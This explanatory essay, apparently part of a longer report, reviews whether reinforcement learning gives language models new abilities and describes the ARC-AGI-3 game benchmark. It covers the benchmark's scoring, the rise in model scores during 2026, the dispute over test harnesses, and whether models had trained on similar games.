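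The researchers then gave the partly trained model ordinary pass-or-fail training. For about 450 steps, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles. This is hard to describe as the model only becoming more reliable at something it could already do. However, the result depended on partial credit, which gives the model more information than a single pass-or-fail mark and is easier to provide for programs than for many other tasks.

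Abdulsalam and colleagues found that a network learned new methods without partial credit. They made the harder strings so long that the network had no room to write out every step. The pretrained network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved such problems within 16 attempts by combining several rewrites into one. For example, it replaced "bae" with "a" directly, instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". The training included easier problems, which gave the network some early successes.

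The shortcuts appeared only if the network had practised chains of reductions in pretraining. Seeing the same number of reductions separately was not enough. Reinforcement learning therefore produced something new, but it did so by combining skills learned in pretraining. The obstacle was also artificial, since the network already knew every step and lacked only the room to write them all down.

In other experiments, the gains beyond the base model were smaller or came with more help. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) gave a small model 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems. The base model solved 57.8% and the GRPO-trained model 60.0%, a difference of two problems. Training that also used guidance from a teacher reached 70.0%, but some of that improvement may have come from the teacher. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent scored higher with two attempts than its base model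 did with sixteen. This is a large practical gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to show what the base model cannot do.

Yue and colleagues were right that a standard training run mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. But the later experiments show that with partial credit, suitable easier problems or longer training, a model can learn to solve problems that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

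### Transfer to other tasks

Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted, so early language models kept surprising their developers with new abilities. Reinforcement learning covers the tasks that a company chooses, so he expects it to produce deep skill in those tasks and fewer improvements elsewhere.

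Transfer seems to depend on how similar the new task is. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had practised with rotating containers and rotating objects separately could often handle both together, though they did worse as the problems grew more complicated. They did poorly when a problem needed a different approach, for example when special starting conditions made the ball repeat the same path.

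Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested their idea on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using puzzles about simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model correctly applied one kind of shortcut in seven of nine test circuits, although neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required it. It had not used any such shortcuts before GRPO. The new shortcut closely resembled two that the model had needed in training, so this is transfer to a similar case.

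Wang and colleagues found that training a model on one problem could also improve its performance in other areas. Training on a geometry problem could improve its algebra, and training on the best single maths problem raised its score on a set of easy science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%. Some of this improvement may again come from better formatting, which helps in every subject.

Researchers often claim that reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised learning from examples, as in the title of Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). In the robot experiments, policies trained by reinforcement learning also did better than imitation policies in altered scenes. But the comparison depends on what the model imitates. Distillation from a stronger model extended what Yue and colleagues' small model could solve, whereas rejection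 fine-tuning on a network's own successes soon stopped producing gains.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation of expert solutions by training two copies of a tool-using agent on the same 200 problems, one with each method. With 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the base agent solved 243, the imitation agent 247 and the reinforcement-learning agent 251. On one set of questions, the imitation agent gained three problems and lost seven, while the reinforcement-learning agent gained five and lost one.

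Pure mathematics was the only subject missing from the training problems. In that subject, the reinforcement-learning agent solved 84 problems, the same number as the base agent. The totals imply that the imitation agent solved slightly more, at 89.

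## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

After training, a model can still learn during a task from what it tries and remembers. Botos and colleagues found that language models could win levels of simple new games in about as many steps as people, but they gave the models a list of the objects on the screen and some hints about games of that kind. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, provides neither. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few actions, and has to work out what the actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

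The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet founded. Its two earlier versions used static puzzles. The solver saw a few pairs of grids, inferred the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent no such examples, so the agent has to gather evidence by acting.

### The games

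The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game is a series of levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers relied only on knowledge they expected every player to have, such as how objects persist, collide, fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

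Random play is almost useless after the tutorial. The foundation used software to try a million random actions on each game and required that they complete none of the later levels. An agent also gets no points for progress within a level, so one that relies on completing a level by chance faces the same sparse reward as in the ten-choice problem.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private games, which are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for its annual contest.

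When ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark, it announced that humans score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So each game can be solved by some people, but a typical person does not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

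### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive. Without it, an agent that took twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. Reasoning, running code and rereading notes do not count as actions.

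In practice, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level, so the hundred-action attempt would end after fifty actions. The agent would score zero on that level and would not reach the next one.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so an agent that finishes the first four at human pace gets 10/15, or 67%. An agent that finishes only the first level, the tutorial, gets 7%. An agent would therefore score 0.5% overall if it completed the tutorial in about one game in 13 and nothing else. An agent that beats the human baseline on a level can earn slightly more than 100% for it, up to a cap, which can make up for a slower level in the same game.

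The human baseline has become easier to match. At launch it was the second-best player's result on each level. By April ARC Prize had replaced this with the upper median. In its example, if four or five people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best result. This may be why frontier AI scored 0.26% in the launch announcement, while the best model of that time scored 0.50% in the April paper. The median still includes only people who completed the level, and different people can set it on different levels.

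### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The first scores were very low, and two months later they had not improved. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

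*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software, or harness, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, the provider adapter, which also lets the model keep its private reasoning from one turn to the next.

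Other companies followed within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November, along with three models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. The table's scores are for the private games unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
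| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The ability to learn unfamiliar games without instructions is not yet common among smaller models. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scores only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

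The foundation also runs a contest for open-source agents. Entries have no internet access during the test, so they cannot use a model such as Astra, and the first to score 100% wins the $700,000 grand prize (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the grand prize.

Tufa Labs had also won a small preview contest in 2025, with an agent much closer to traditional deep RL. The agent used a convolutional network, trained by reinforcement learning, to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those first. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation said this agent and the runner-up searched as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance.

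### Training an agent to learn from memory

The models in the table, like those that Botos and colleagues tested, learned each game only in memory, without changing their weights. Researchers had been training agents to learn this way for about a decade, and called the approach meta-reinforcement learning.

One of the first such methods was RL², which Duan and colleagues published in 2016. An RL² agent trains on a long series of different tasks, rather than on one task as an ordinary agent does, and gets several episodes on each. Its network keeps its memory between episodes of the same task and loses it when the task changes. The network also receives its last action and reward as inputs, so its next action can depend on what has just worked. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task, including the early ones, when the agent has little information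 about the task.

Ghosh and colleagues' example of two levers, one of which gives 1 point per pull while the other takes away 2, shows why this teaches an agent to explore. Suppose the experimenter swaps the levers at random before each task, and the agent gets ten pulls. If it always pulls the left lever, it loses 5 points on average. If it pulls neither, it scores 0. If it tries one lever and then sticks with whichever is good, it gets 10 points when the first guess is right and −2 + 9 = 7 when it is wrong, an average of 8.5. Training, which changes the weights slowly, therefore favours weights that make the agent test a lever and remember the result, so that it can learn quickly within each task using its memory.

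In 2023, DeepMind's AdA did this on a much larger scale. DeepMind trained a transformer with a long memory on a huge range of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for its current ability. On new tasks from the same world, it improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as human players. OpenAI's robot hand had learned to adapt in a similar way, inferring the properties of its cube from the first few seconds of handling it.

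These agents adapted to new tasks of the kind they had trained on, because the same generator or simulator produced both the training and test tasks, as in Procgen. Language models acquire the ability to learn from memory less directly, by predicting varied text and then by reinforcement learning on long tasks where early attempts provide information for later ones. If they did not train on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, their results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than AdA's.

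### Writing down the rules

The models' notes give some idea of how they learn a game. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In one with coloured mechanisms that change length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes recorded which cell to click to rotate something, or the player's position on turn five, the direction it faced (west) and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and concise.

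Notes like these can be better than a record of past screens because they separate the rules from the situation. If the agent knows that a certain click shortens a bar by one unit, it can work out the effect of three clicks without trying them, and it can use the same rule on the next level.

In a separate test, Astra had a code interpreter and used it to turn its rules into software. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then another for combat when it met guards, and a third when it met moving patrols. A further program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen. The foundation warns against comparing this test with the human results, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

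A system called Schema makes models work like this from the start (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The model first decides which groups of cells in the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes those properties. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises it when a prediction fails. The model uses the program to plan its actions.

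EMPA also inferred a game's rules as a program, but it could only consider rules expressible in the language the games were written in. Schema's model has to invent the objects and the rules from a grid of numbers. The program it writes is a world model in the same sense as DreamerV3's, but a person can read it. The program can also be exactly right after a few observations, whereas a neural network has to approximate the rules from many examples.

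Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35%, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, and because anyone designing a harness can study the public games in advance. Still, the model's weights were the same with and without Schema, so most of the difference must come from how the model organised its observations.

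### The dispute over test software

OpenAI investigated Sol's 7.8% score because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. It traced much of the poor performance to the standard harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

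The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens. People take about 50 actions to finish a level in the public games, so the harness could have dropped the start of a level before a model reached the end.

OpenAI changed one setting to keep the private reasoning and another, called compaction, to replace old parts of the record with a summary instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch each time.

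In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers who built it had seen only three of the public games. The foundation concluded that harnesses of this kind mostly measure how much their designers know about the games, so it kept them off the official leaderboard and used a plain one instead.

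That objection does not apply to OpenAI's settings, which contain nothing about these games. Chollet accepted this and, The Decoder reports, considers general-purpose settings fair if all customers can use them and they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies are harder to compare when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

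TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published, because the scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With reasoning kept between turns, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, though Sol's 38.3% is for the easier public games. The headline comparison exaggerated the improvement, but Astra was far better than Sol in both settings.

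TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the adapter's advantage probably comes mainly from a fuller record of the game.

The adapter is the fairer test of how quickly an agent can learn a new game. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and an agent that learns from memory can hardly learn if the software keeps erasing that memory. The standard harness tests the narrower skill of writing down what will be needed later. The ranking also differs, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leading with the adapter.

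### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even in games they could solve. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail to learn how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

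By the usual definition of sample efficiency, this is better than human performance, and it came without any training on these games. But counting only actions makes the comparison with people look fairer than it is.

Human testers had little reason to limit their actions. They received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and the foundation asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on a game. Testers in that position will often press a key just to see what it does. A model can think for any length of time before each action, and only the actions count. It may therefore be replacing experiments with thought, which is a real ability, but the human players had less time and less incentive to use it.

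Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Like the Atari agents that made more updates per step, Astra makes up for limited experience with a large amount of computation.

The games suit this approach because they are deterministic. One observation can be enough to establish a rule, and a long plan works exactly as the model calculated. If an action worked only three times in four, the agent would have to repeat its experiments and plan for failures. The games also change only when the player acts, and each has a definite goal. An agent that learns these rules in 20 actions might still need hours of practice to learn a physical task such as plugging in a cable. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does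 not regard Astra as an artificial general intelligence.

The count also excludes the enormous amount of training that came before the game. Astra's score, like the results of Botos and colleagues, is therefore not evidence against Patel's complaint about the total amount of data. It does weaken his related claim that even a trained model needs a great deal of data to learn something new, at least for a small game with fixed rules.

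### Had the models practised on similar games?

The result would mean much less if companies had trained their models on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this by repeatedly having a model invent games in the same style, play them and train on its successful attempts. With enough variations, the private games would no longer be unfamiliar, and the model, like AdA, would be adapting to new tasks from a familiar family.

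The foundation believes that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code those puzzles use. The foundation had not mentioned the code or the name of the test in its instructions, so the model must have seen such puzzles in training.

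Nobody has published similar evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3, but developers had months to imitate the format, since the first preview games appeared in July 2025 and the 25 public ones in March 2026. Scores then rose from under 1% to almost 100% between May and September. Training for the test could explain this rise, but so could a general improvement at long tasks, and OpenAI's models improved greatly at mathematics and programming over the same period.

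The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which gives some protection against targeted training. According to ARC Prize, one prizewinning team in the contest's June round noted that its results on the public games did not predict its leaderboard position well. Practice on imitations of the public games would teach a model the format, the controls and the habit of testing each action, but not the rules of the private games. Astra's notes also show it working out specific rules as it played. Targeted training could therefore explain part of the improvement, but Astra would still have learned each new game by playing it.

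In April, the foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models do well only where they have plenty of knowledge of the subject and a way to check their answers exactly, whereas people can reason about things they know nothing about. The games were meant to expose this difference, and for a few months they did. The argument may still be right if the models had a great deal of practice on similar games, but if they had little, it is wrong, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

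Results from the first days of a new kind of test are better evidence because developers have had no chance to prepare for it. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the discovery of existing rules.
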